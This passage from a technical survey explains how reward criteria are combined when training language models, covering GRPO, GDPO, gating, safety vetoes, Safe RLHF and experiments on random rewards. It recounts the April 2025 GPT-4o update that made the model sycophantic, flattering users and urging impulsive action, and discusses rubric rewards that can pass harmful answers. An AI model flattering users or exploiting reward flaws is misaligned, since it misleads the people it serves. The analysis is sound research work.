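This method beat RLHF by an average of 3.29 and 2.30 points across seven benchmarks on two models trained for step-by-step reasoning, but by only 0.50 points on a model without that training. Almost half of the 3.29 points came from a single chat benchmark. A simpler method that directly makes the preferred answers more likely did much worse with the same preference data, so the gain didn't come from the extra data alone.

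The multiple-choice questions could not completely replace judged rewards. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model only on these questions, its answers became very short, so they added a small amount of training with a reward model. The answer key also comes from earlier judgements, so it can be wrong about which answer is better, even though a program can check perfectly whether the model's choice matches the key.

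### What a list leaves out

Critics of rubrics object that a list of criteria may omit something important, as with the earlier medical answer that passed every check but recommended the wrong drug. A doctor judging the answer as a whole would reject it, even if she had not thought to write a rule against that drug.

The experiments with a single fiction criterion are direct evidence that training can damage qualities a rubric omits. A rubric with thirteen criteria omits less, but training could still damage any quality it leaves out. Chen and colleagues cite a finding by Gupta and colleagues that complex reward functions are hard to approximate with fixed rubrics.

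Rubrics can also include criteria that don't matter. One science question in the dataset of Gunjal and colleagues asks about the solubility of boric acid and how "immulcifiers" (apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers") affect it. The reference answer is a single sentence saying that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene. From this, o3-mini produced a rubric with seven criteria, one of which, rated important, requires an explanation of "immulcifiers". A policy that ignored the meaningless word would lose reward.

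Overlapping criteria can also give one part of an answer more weight than anyone intended. In the bicarbonate rubric, explaining that a partial correction avoids the dangers of correcting too fast meets two criteria with a combined weight of 1.6, while recommending the right dose earns only 1.0.

Letting the judge form the overall score could solve some of these problems, because the judge can consider a dangerous drug that isn't on the list. But Gunjal and colleagues told their judge to base its score on how well the answer satisfied the rubric, which discourages it from considering anything else. Researchers could relax that instruction, but the judge could then rely more on the vague preferences that rubrics were meant to replace. They could also add criteria for new failures, but someone would first have to notice those failures in answers that already score well.

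## How several criteria are combined into one training signal

GRPO uses only one advantage for each answer, however many criteria the answer is judged on. Engineers therefore combine the scores with a formula, which sets how much clarity counts relative to accuracy and whether any amount of clarity can make up for a dangerous error. Different formulas can push a policy in opposite directions even when the judge's scores are the same.

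### The weights a sum really uses

The most common formula is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

A weighted sum assumes a constant exchange rate between criteria. If accuracy has a weight of 0.7 and clarity 0.3, a gain of 0.7 in clarity always offsets a loss of 0.3 in accuracy, even if the loss turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The constant rate is also why no choice of weights selected the hospital's balanced policy.

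GRPO adds a complication, because it divides by the standard deviation of the totals. Let σₖ be the standard deviation of criterion k within a group of answers, σ the standard deviation of the totals, and zₖ an answer's score on criterion k after subtracting the mean and dividing by σₖ. Then

advantage = (w₁σ₁/σ)z₁ + (w₂σ₂/σ)z₂ + … + (wₙσₙ/σ)zₙ

A criterion's influence is therefore its weight multiplied by the spread of its scores. Designers choose the weights, but the spread depends on the answers the policy gives.

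Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, ran into this problem when they trained a language model to care for simulated dementia patients. A judge scored each dialogue from 0 to 8 for progress on a care task, such as getting the patient to take medication. A fixed rule also scored every turn by how much the patient's distress rose or fell. In their example, the task score has a variance of about 4 and the distress score about 0.3, because most turns leave distress unchanged. If the two scores vary independently and have equal weights, distress accounts for only 0.3/4.3, or 7%, of the variance in the total, so equal weights do not make the two equally important.

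### Normalising each criterion separately

An obvious remedy is to standardise each criterion before adding them together. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia developed this method in *GDPO* (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization). GDPO calculates a separate advantage for each criterion within the group, then takes a weighted sum of these advantages. It then standardises the sums across the whole training batch, so that adding more criteria doesn't make the updates larger.

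The simplest case has two answers and two yes-or-no criteria:

| Criteria met by each answer | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages before the batch step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None; one | 0, 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| None; both | 0, 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| One; both | 1, 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

In the second row, the totals are 0 and 2, with a mean of 1 and a sample standard deviation of 1.41. GRPO divides the differences of −1 and +1 by 1.41 and gets −0.71 and +0.71. In the first row, both the differences and the standard deviation are half as large, so the result is the same. GRPO therefore reinforces the better answer equally whether it beats its rival on one criterion or both. GDPO gives the better answer +0.71 for each criterion it wins, which adds up to +1.41 in the second row.

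Normalising each criterion separately doesn't recover all the information lost in a total. With equal weights, it provides no signal when three answers score (1, 1, 0) on one criterion and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so that every total is 1. The two sets of advantages are exact opposites and cancel, although Liu and colleagues say that the method does provide a signal in this case. GDPO can separate answers with equal totals when some criteria are met less often than others. Take four answers, of which one meets only the first of three criteria, one meets only the second, and two meet only the third. GRPO gives all four an advantage of zero, while GDPO gives +0.13 to the first two and −0.13 to the other two. Using GDPO therefore assumes that rare successes deserve more credit, which is reasonable if they are rare because they are difficult.

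GDPO also gives score differences equal weight after rescaling, however small they were originally, which is risky for judged rewards. Suppose a right answer scores 1 for accuracy and 0.50 for style, while a wrong answer scores 0 and 0.51. The totals are 1.50 and 0.51, so GRPO gives the right answer +0.71. GDPO gives it +0.71 for accuracy and −0.71 for style, for a total of zero. The 0.01 difference in style, which may be noise in the judge's scores, cancels the right answer's advantage in accuracy.

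GRPO has the opposite weakness when criteria conflict. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, point out that opposing scores can cancel in the total and leave a standard deviation close to zero, which magnifies any remaining noise. For example, four answers might score 1, 1, 0 and 0 for accuracy and 0, 0, 1 and 0.98 for brevity. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0.98, and GRPO gives the last answer an advantage of −1.5 because its total is 0.02 below the others. GDPO gives it about −0.02. GRPO therefore handles noise better when the noise is in a nearly constant criterion, and GDPO does when it is in a nearly constant total.

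### What GDPO gained in practice

Liu and colleagues first tested their method on tool calling, in which a model has to request an outside program by the right name and with the right inputs. One reward was 1 or 0 for the correct format. The other ran from −3 to 3, depending on how closely the request matched a reference. They trained two small Qwen models for 100 steps and averaged the results over five runs:

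| Model and training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion parameters, before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters, before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The third row is for a simpler remedy, leaving out the division. Totals of 0 and 2 then give advantages of −1 and +1, and totals of 0 and 1 give −0.5 and +0.5, so GRPO can distinguish the two cases. But that was not enough for the model to learn the format, perhaps because the correctness reward has a wider range and still dominated the sum.

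For mathematics, each answer earned a reward of 1 for being correct and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. On AIME, GDPO beat GRPO by 6.3 percentage points with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 2.9 points with a 7-billion-parameter one and 2.3 points with a Qwen model. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate in ten of the fifteen comparisons and GRPO in four, with one tie. GDPO also produced fewer answers over the length limit in all fifteen.

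On AIME, all three models became less accurate after training, but GDPO reduced their accuracy less than GRPO did. The smallest model scored 29.8% before training, 29.4% after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. Before training, however, the models exceeded the length limit on 71% to 92% of their answers. GDPO thus gave a better compromise between accuracy and length.

In a coding experiment with a third reward for programs that run without errors, programs from GDPO and GRPO passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's had fewer bugs on all four benchmarks. Chen and colleagues provide some outside support, reporting an average gain of 2% over GRPO on questions about images. But most of these rewards came from rules, so the results don't show how well GDPO works with a noisy judge of style.

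### When the easy criterion wins

Even after normalisation, weights may not control what a policy learns first. In the mathematics runs on the smallest model, where stopping early was easier than solving a competition problem, both methods reached nearly the maximum reward for length within about 100 steps, while accuracy fell.

Liu and colleagues tried to correct this in the 7-billion-parameter model by reducing the weight on length. Lowering it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by less than 1.5 percentage points. The model clearly began to write longer answers only at 0.25.

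GRPO's results were insensitive to the length weight partly because the weight can cancel out. If all four answers to a hard problem are wrong but two are short, a length weight of 0.25 gives totals of 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the short answers get +0.87 and the long ones −0.87, the same as with a weight of 1. Training therefore rewards brevity at full strength on problems the policy can't solve. GDPO applies weights after standardising each criterion, so they don't cancel within the group in this way, but its results were almost as insensitive to them.

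Gating deals with the problem by counting the easier criterion only when an answer meets the harder one. For these rewards,

reward = correct + w × correct × short

where "correct" and "short" are each 1 or 0. With w at 1, a short, correct answer earns 2, a long, correct one earns 1, and a wrong answer earns nothing at any length. The table shows the effect on the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME results:

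| Training | Accuracy | Over the length limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, gated length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, gated length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only gated GDPO beat the original model, and it kept most answers short. The gate also made the weights work as intended, so lowering the weight on length now steadily increased the number of overlong answers. The gate helped GRPO less, improving its accuracy on AIME but not on any of the other four benchmarks.

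Gating assumes that the secondary criterion has no value when an answer falls below the threshold. That is sensible for the length of a wrong answer, but less so for a medical answer that gets one detail wrong and still tells a patient to call an ambulance. A gate also needs a reliable check, because an answer wrongly marked as failing loses credit for all the criteria that depend on the gate. When every answer in a group fails, the policy can't learn anything from the gated reward.

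### Trading safety for success

In the caregiver experiments of Song and colleagues, adding the rewards for task success and safety could favor success at the expense of safety. For example, the caregiver commits a violation by agreeing when a patient who has already taken his pills proposes to take more. Song and colleagues warn that under GDPO, a dialogue with a task score of 8 and a violation could get a higher advantage than a safe dialogue with a task score of 5. They present this as a possibility, not a measured result, but the arithmetic is easy to reproduce.

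Suppose a group contains only these two dialogues. The unsafe one gets +0.71 for the task and −0.71 for safety, while the safe one gets the reverse. Each dialogue's scores add up to zero, so training makes neither more likely. Now add a third criterion, the patient's mood at the end. The patient who got his extra pills is calmer, so the unsafe dialogue gets another +0.71 and training makes it more likely.

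A larger penalty for violations wouldn't help if engineers applied it before normalisation, because dividing by its standard deviation gives 0.71 whether the raw penalty is 5 or 500. They would have to increase the weight after normalisation, and enough other criteria could still outweigh the penalty.

Song and colleagues instead gave safety a veto:

advantage = performance advantage, if the dialogue is safe

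advantage = −16, if it contains a violation

The performance advantage combines five criteria. For each one, the method ranks the dialogues and spreads the ranks evenly between −1 and +1, giving tied dialogues the middle of the ranks they occupy. A safe dialogue can't score below −5, so every dialogue with a violation ranks below every safe one.

Ranking also limits the effect of outliers. If one dialogue in ten reduces the patient's distress by a point and the others change nothing, standardisation gives +2.85 to the one and −0.32 to each of the others, while ranking gives +1 and −0.11. The proportions are the same, but the criterion no longer outweighs the other criteria just because success on it is rare. But like standardisation, ranking ignores how large a difference is, so a gap of one hundredth can still count as much as a large one.

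The table gives the results for 200 new scenarios, with a separate language model as the grader:

| Training | Caregiving quality (0 to 1) | Dialogues with a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 0.67 | 11.5% |
| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| GDPO with the veto | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| Ranks and turn-by-turn rewards, no veto | 0.82 | 6.8% |
| Ranks, turn-by-turn rewards and the veto | 0.82 | 2.1% |

Adding the veto to GDPO made the caregiver safer but slightly worse at its job. Adding it to the stronger method did not reduce performance on this measure, so the apparent tradeoff between safety and performance depended on how well the rest of the reward was working. The patients were simulated, though, and a violation rate of 2.1% would be alarming on a real ward. The veto also penalizes all violations equally. A policy receives −16 whether it gives a patient an unnecessary vitamin or a fatal dose, so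 it can't learn from the veto that the vitamin is the less serious mistake.

### A penalty that depends on the group

Creative writing needs a less drastic rule, because breaking a word limit is not catastrophic. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Tencent, combined a writing score with checks on explicit instructions. A reward model trained on 200,000 human comparisons scored the writing. A language model listed the requirements in each prompt, such as length and format, and checked whether an answer met all of them.

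RLMR deducts a penalty from every answer that breaks a requirement, and makes it just large enough to push all of them below the group's average. If n answers have original scores that add up to S, k of them break a requirement, the best of those k scores m, and the designer wants a gap of at least g below the new average, then

penalty ≥ (n × m + n × g − S) / (n − k)

In the example that Liao and colleagues give, three answers have scores that add up to 19, one of them breaks a requirement despite scoring 8, and the gap is 1. The penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4. If the other two answers score 9 and 2, the advantages change as follows:

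| Answer | Writing score | Advantage without penalty | Score after penalty | Advantage after penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good, follows instructions | 9 | +0.70 | 9 | +1.11 |
| Good, breaks an instruction | 8 | +0.44 | 4 | −0.28 |
| Poor, follows instructions | 2 | −1.14 | 2 | −0.83 |

The penalty makes training discourage the answer that broke the instruction, which it would otherwise reinforce, but training still discourages the poor answer more. RLMR therefore gives instructions less priority than a veto would, on the assumption that a badly written answer can be worse than one that breaks an instruction. The formula has no solution if every answer breaks a requirement, because n − k is then zero, so Liao and colleagues discard such groups, along with groups in which all the scores are very high or very low.

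They compared RLMR with simpler rewards on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. WritingBench measures writing quality out of 10, and the other two benchmarks measure how well a model follows instructions:

| Reward | WritingBench | ComplexBench | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 6.14 | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Writing score only | 7.05 | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Instruction checks only | 5.73 | 83.9% | 82.8% |
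| Equally weighted sum | 7.13 | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR without discarding groups | 7.34 | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 79.0% | 86.7% |

Training on either reward alone harmed what the other measured. With only the writing score, answers grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average, which made it hard to respect word limits. RLMR did better than the equally weighted sum on all three benchmarks, but only partly because of the penalty. Most of the improvement in writing came from discarding uninformative groups; the penalty alone raised the writing score only from 7.13 to 7.34. The penalty accounted for more of the improvement in following instructions.

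Human evaluators preferred RLMR's answers to those of the model trained on the writing score alone in 45.5% of comparisons, and to those of the model trained on the equally weighted sum in 33.5%. The rest were ties or losses. The paper's abstract gives a win rate of 72.75%, which matches neither figure.

### A penalty that adjusts during training

Designers may care less about how an answer ranks in its group than about how often a policy causes harm overall. They can then set a limit and let an algorithm find the penalty that enforces it, which automates the search for a suitable refusal penalty described earlier. The goal is to maximise average helpfulness while keeping average cost at or below a limit, where cost measures harm. Each answer earns

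reward = helpfulness − λ × cost

and after each round of training,

new λ = old λ + step size × (average cost − limit), but never below 0

If 7% of answers are harmful, the limit is 2% and the step size is 10, λ rises by 0.5. The penalty for harm grows until the harmful rate drops below the limit, and then λ starts to fall.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this method to chatbots in *Safe RLHF*. They asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then fitted a reward model to the helpfulness judgements and a cost model to the harmlessness judgements. Setting a limit on cost requires a scale with a meaningful zero, which ordinary comparisons don't provide, so they also had people label each answer as safe or unsafe. They trained the cost model to give safe answers negative costs and unsafe answers positive costs.

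A good average can hide bad individual results, as with the hospital's coin toss. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one very harmful answer with a cost of +9 average zero, so they would satisfy a limit of zero on the average cost. For rare catastrophes, the caregiver's veto is closer to what most designers want.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) put the limits on desirable criteria instead. They estimated the point at which overoptimisation begins for each criterion, and used adjustable weights to keep the policy from passing it. They found that these points shifted when the criteria were correlated, so limits measured for each criterion separately may be wrong for the combination.

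### Transforming scores before adding them

A sum can also favour balanced answers without any limits if each extra point on a criterion is worth less than the one before. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Zihao Wang and colleagues (2024) derived such a transformation for reward models based on the Bradley-Terry formula:

transformed score = log(1 / (1 + e^−(score − reference score)))

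The fraction inside the logarithm is the Bradley-Terry probability that people would prefer the answer to one with the reference score. If "good" means better than the reference, this is the probability that the answer is good on that criterion. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying these probabilities, so if the criteria are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on all of them.

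Two answers show the difference, with scores measured from the reference:

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Plain sum | Chance of being good on both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer A | 6 | −2 | 4 | 12% |
| Answer B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 67% |

A, which is extremely helpful but probably harmful, has the higher plain sum, but B's total is much higher after the transformation. Raising A's harmlessness by 1.5 points would add 1.15 to its transformed total, about 7.5 times as much as the same increase would add to B's. Training therefore focuses on whatever is weakest and gains little from pursuing an extreme score that may be a reward model's mistake. When Wang and his co-authors trained models to be helpful and harmless, they reported substantially better results with the transformation than with plain sums.

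The reference score has to be a sensible standard for a "good" answer. If it is too low, almost every answer passes and the differences between their rewards nearly disappear. If it is too high, the curve is almost straight and the result is close to an ordinary sum. The scores also have to be well calibrated, because an overconfident reward model will make the curve bend in the wrong place.

### Comparing answers under criteria written for each pair

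All these formulas start from scores for individual answers. *Writing-Zero* started from comparisons instead, and the same team has since extended the idea. In the system that Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, describe, a language model reads two answers, lists the important differences between them, and writes weighted criteria for that pair. A fixed set of guidelines tells it how to choose criteria and which failures to treat as unacceptable. The judge then gives each criterion a verdict from −2 (the first answer is much worse) to +2 (much better), and a program calculates

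preference = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of weights

Suppose the judge writes criteria for accuracy, tone and concision with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and gives verdicts of +1, −2 and +1. The preference is the weighted average, (5 − 6 + 2)/10 = +0.1, so the judge slightly prefers the first answer. The training reward then adds a bonus for each requirement, such as a word limit, that the answer meets and subtracts the same amount for each one it breaks.

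As in *Writing-Zero*, the judge compares the answers in a group with one picked at random, so it doesn't have to compare every pair. But when preferences form a cycle, like those of the earlier judge who preferred essay A to B, B to C, and C to A, the ranking depends on which answer is picked. If the program picks A, then C comes first and B last. If it picks B, then A comes first and C last. The criteria can also change from pair to pair, so +0.5 for accuracy in one comparison may not mean the same as +0.5 for tone in another, but GRPO-style training treats them as equal. The method does not assume that a judge can give consistent absolute scores, but it still assumes that preferences from different comparisons share a scale.

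Jia and colleagues trained the same starting model on the same data with three different rewards:

| Benchmark | Conventional reward model | Rubric, one answer at a time | Rubric, in pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| JudgeMark-v2 | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| Chinese Simple QA | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| Average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

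Pairwise comparison accounted for about two thirds of the average gain. But nearly three quarters of the gain came from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model judges writing. The score on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, fell slightly.

Listing the differences between the two answers seems to help the judge, since a criterion is more useful if the answers differ on it. On a benchmark of preference judgements, the full system was right 90.7% of the time, compared with 88.9% without the list and 86.2% when it wrote the criteria before seeing either answer.

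### When the raters disagree

A designer who combines accuracy and clarity can see both scores. But when people disagree about which answer is better, a conventional reward model combines their opinions without anyone choosing a formula. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that if comparisons cover all pairs of answers equally, fitting a single score to everyone's choices ranks the answers by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that gives an option points for every rival it beats on each voter's ranking.

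Suppose five people rank three explanations of a blood test. Explanation A is precise but technical, B is plain and fairly precise, and C is plain but vague. Three people care most about precision and rank them A, B, C. The other two want plain language and rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share who prefer it to each rival | Borda count | Fitted Bradley-Terry score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% to B, 60% to C | 1.2 | 1.24 |
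| B | 40% to A, 100% to C | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% to A, 0% to B | 0.4 | 0 |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B has the highest Borda count and the highest fitted score. The reward model would predict that 58% of people prefer B to A, when 60% prefer A. More comparisons in the same proportions would not correct this error, because they would produce the same scores. If nobody had sampled C, the model would have ranked A first, so the winner depends partly on which bad answers are in the data.

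B may well be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last. The Borda count gives some weight to strong minority objections, which majority rule ignores. But engineers usually haven't chosen this rule, and they can't tell from the score whether raters disagreed. An answer that everyone finds mediocre can get the same score as one that half the raters love and the other half consider dangerous.

The same result applies to anything that influences a choice but isn't recorded in the data, which the researchers call hidden context. A single rater who focuses on accuracy in the morning and tone in the afternoon has the same effect as two raters with different priorities. The researchers propose estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range indicates disagreement, and a cautious designer can train on the low end of it. In their experiments with chatbots,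 training on the low end made models less likely to comply with prompts designed to get around their safety training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

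OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for such things as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

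OpenAI hasn't published the formula it used, so we can't tell whether a different one would have prevented the problem. But a simple example shows how adding a second signal can weaken the first, even if the first keeps the same weight. Suppose a flattering answer scores half a standard deviation below average on the main signal, so its advantage is −0.5. Engineers then add user ratings with the same weight and standard deviation, and the answer scores one standard deviation above average on those. If the two signals are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of their sum is about 1.41 times that of either one. GRPO would then give the answer an advantage of (−0.5 + 1)/1.41, or about +0.35, so training would reinforce an answer it previously discouraged.

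Recording each criterion separately would have helped only if sycophancy had been one of the criteria, and none of OpenAI's tests before release measured it. The standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the measured results were positive.

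## Whether the kind of reward changes what is learned

Whether a program or a judge gives the reward matters less if a model learns the same things from both. This is hard to check, because developers usually train on maths problems with an answer checker and on conversation with a reward model. If the models then have different strengths, the difference could come from the prompts or from the rewards.

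In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts and the reward independently to separate their effects. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Every run used PPO with the same settings and made 15 passes through 5,000 prompts.

The prompts came from competition maths, a set of web questions, and ordinary chat requests. The web questions were mostly about science and engineering and had reference answers. The chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong, had no reference answers.

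For the maths problems, a program checked the final answer. For the web questions, a small model compared the final answer with the reference. A reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, was the alternative to both, and it scored the whole response without seeing a reference. The two maths runs used the same problems in the same order, so they differed only in the reward. Chat prompts could not be combined with a verifier because there was nothing to check the answers against.

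### Similar at maths, far apart in conversation

The table shows the results as percentages. MATH500 contains 500 competition problems, and HumanEval contains 164 programming tasks. For AlpacaEval 2, a language model compares answers to 805 requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and the score is the win rate, corrected for answer length.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
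| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths, program | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, model verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The model trained on chat with rewards from a reward model solved only three fewer MATH500 problems than the one trained on maths with rewards from a program, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned maths or statistics. These results favour the view that a single number is enough, since PPO produced much the same maths skills whether the number came from a rule or a model's judgement.

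In conversation, the same two models scored 61.2 and 29.9. Switching from the program to the reward model added only 4.4 points on maths problems and 12.7 on web questions, so the reward alone doesn't explain this gap. When the reward model was used for both, moving from maths to chat prompts added 26.9 points. A reward model can reinforce a clear explanation or a suitable tone only if the sampled answers differ in these ways, and answers to competition problems differ little except in the solution.

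Training on more checkable questions didn't close the gap. General-Reasoner, which another team trained on 46 times as many web questions with the same model verifier, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2. This supports the view that reliable checking is what matters, but it also shows a limit of that view, because even a nearly perfect answer checker can provide no training signal for the other qualities of a good reply.

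Training on maths with the program scored slightly higher on AIME than training on chat with the reward model, 14.3 against 11.7, and Yin and colleagues conclude that training on maths still helps with the hardest problems. The evidence for this is weak, because repeating one of their other runs with a different random seed changed its AIME score by 1.5 points, and the order reversed when they used an 8-billion-parameter model, with 15.7 for chat and 13.5 for maths.

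The verifiers' lead was more consistent on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Both verifier runs beat the chat run by 2.0 to 5.8 points on all three models that Yin and colleagues tested. But on HumanEval, the chat run did best on the 8-billion-parameter model.

### Mixing the rewards and using them in sequence

Yin and colleagues also tried to get both kinds of improvement in one model:

| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
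| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half maths, half chat, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Half maths with the program, half chat with the reward model | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Maths with the program, then chat with the reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat with the reward model, then maths with the program | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

Using one reward model for everything gave the best AlpacaEval 2 score of the four. Using the program for maths gave slightly better maths scores, but the maths differences are about as large as those between repeated runs. In the second row, Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the program's zeros and ones. The divisor affects how strongly each half of the prompts influences the policy, so a different one might have given a different balance.

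The order of training had a clearer effect. After chat training, a second stage on maths lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 61.2 to 52.2, while a second stage on web questions lowered it only to 60.4. Starting with maths gave the highest MATH500 score of any 4-billion-parameter run. But the sequential runs had twice as much training as the others, so their higher scores may not come from the order alone.

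These experiments show that a reward model's single score can improve conversation without lowering maths scores, at least at this scale. They don't test whether several criteria need separate numbers, because none of them gave the policy a vector reward.

### What could explain the shared gains

The conversation results come from model judges, which might share preferences with the reward model. Yin and colleagues therefore had a second judge, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, regrade three of the models. It gave lower scores overall, but still scored the chat-trained model higher on AlpacaEval 2, at 21.9 against 8.9 for the model trained on maths with the program. Longer answers don't explain the gap either, because the chat-trained model also led by 77.0 to 62.8 on a version of Arena-Hard that corrects for length and formatting.

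Two smaller reward models produced similar results, but they belong to the same Skywork family and learned from the same human preferences. The experiments also cover only models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, 5,000 prompts per stage, and short answers without extended reasoning. Results could differ with larger models or longer training.

It is unclear why the reward model improved maths at all. Yin and colleagues suggest that it may encode some aspects of correctness. People usually prefer right answers to wrong ones, so a reward model may learn to recognise sound working. If so, it was acting as a fairly reliable verifier, and the maths results support the view that checking matters as much as they support the view that any single-number reward is enough.

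Another possibility is that the model could already solve these problems and training only got it to answer properly. The programming results suggest this. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems raised its HumanEval score from 32.9% to 87.2%, but the problems contained almost no programming, so they are unlikely to have taught it Python. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 7.3% after one pass through the maths prompts and 81.1% by the fifth. Yin and colleagues think that the early scores mostly reflect how quickly each model learned the response format.

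They argue that the maths gains go beyond formatting. On MATH500, the share of answers with reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%, while answers with correct reasoning in the wrong format were rare from the start. But they counted endless repetition as a reasoning error. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the original model's answers hit the length limit, compared with at most 3.2% for the trained models, so part of the improvement in maths may have come from learning when to stop.

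### Training on random rewards

If training mostly draws out existing abilities, even a poor reward might work. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this with GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specialises in maths. It solved 49.4% of MATH500 before training. They tried five rewards:

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH500 (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
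| The model's own most common answer from 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss decided) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Assigning rewards by coin toss therefore produced almost three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. The wrong answers were the ones the model had given most often, so some may have been close to right, and rewarding them may have reinforced mostly sound reasoning. This can't explain the gain from the coin toss, which assigned rewards regardless of the answer.

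Shao and colleagues attribute part of the gain from random rewards to the model writing code more often. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It was right in 60.9% of the solutions with code and 28.0% of those without. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to about 95%. If the accuracy of each kind of solution had stayed the same, this change alone would have raised overall accuracy from 49.4% to about 59%.

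To check that code was responsible, the researchers made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose by 15 points without any training. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models did worse with the same opening because they couldn't use code in this way.

The random reward seems to have encouraged code because of clipping, GRPO's limit on how far each token's probability can move. Random advantages average zero, so without clipping, their upward and downward pushes on each token's probability would cancel out. For a token with a probability of 0.9, a 20% limit stops downward pushes at 0.72 and upward pushes at 1.08, which a probability can never reach. Clipping therefore blocks some of the downward pushes on common tokens but none of the upward ones, which strengthens the model's existing habits. When the researchers removed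 clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved accuracy, which rose or fell by chance.

On other models, the quality of the reward mattered much more. OLMo models improved substantially only when they were rewarded for correct answers, and random rewards nearly always failed on Llama models too. This supports the view that reliable checking matters, except where a model already has a good habit that almost any training can strengthen. Shao and colleagues add in the 2026 revision of their paper that the gains from random rewards don't reflect real improvements in capability.

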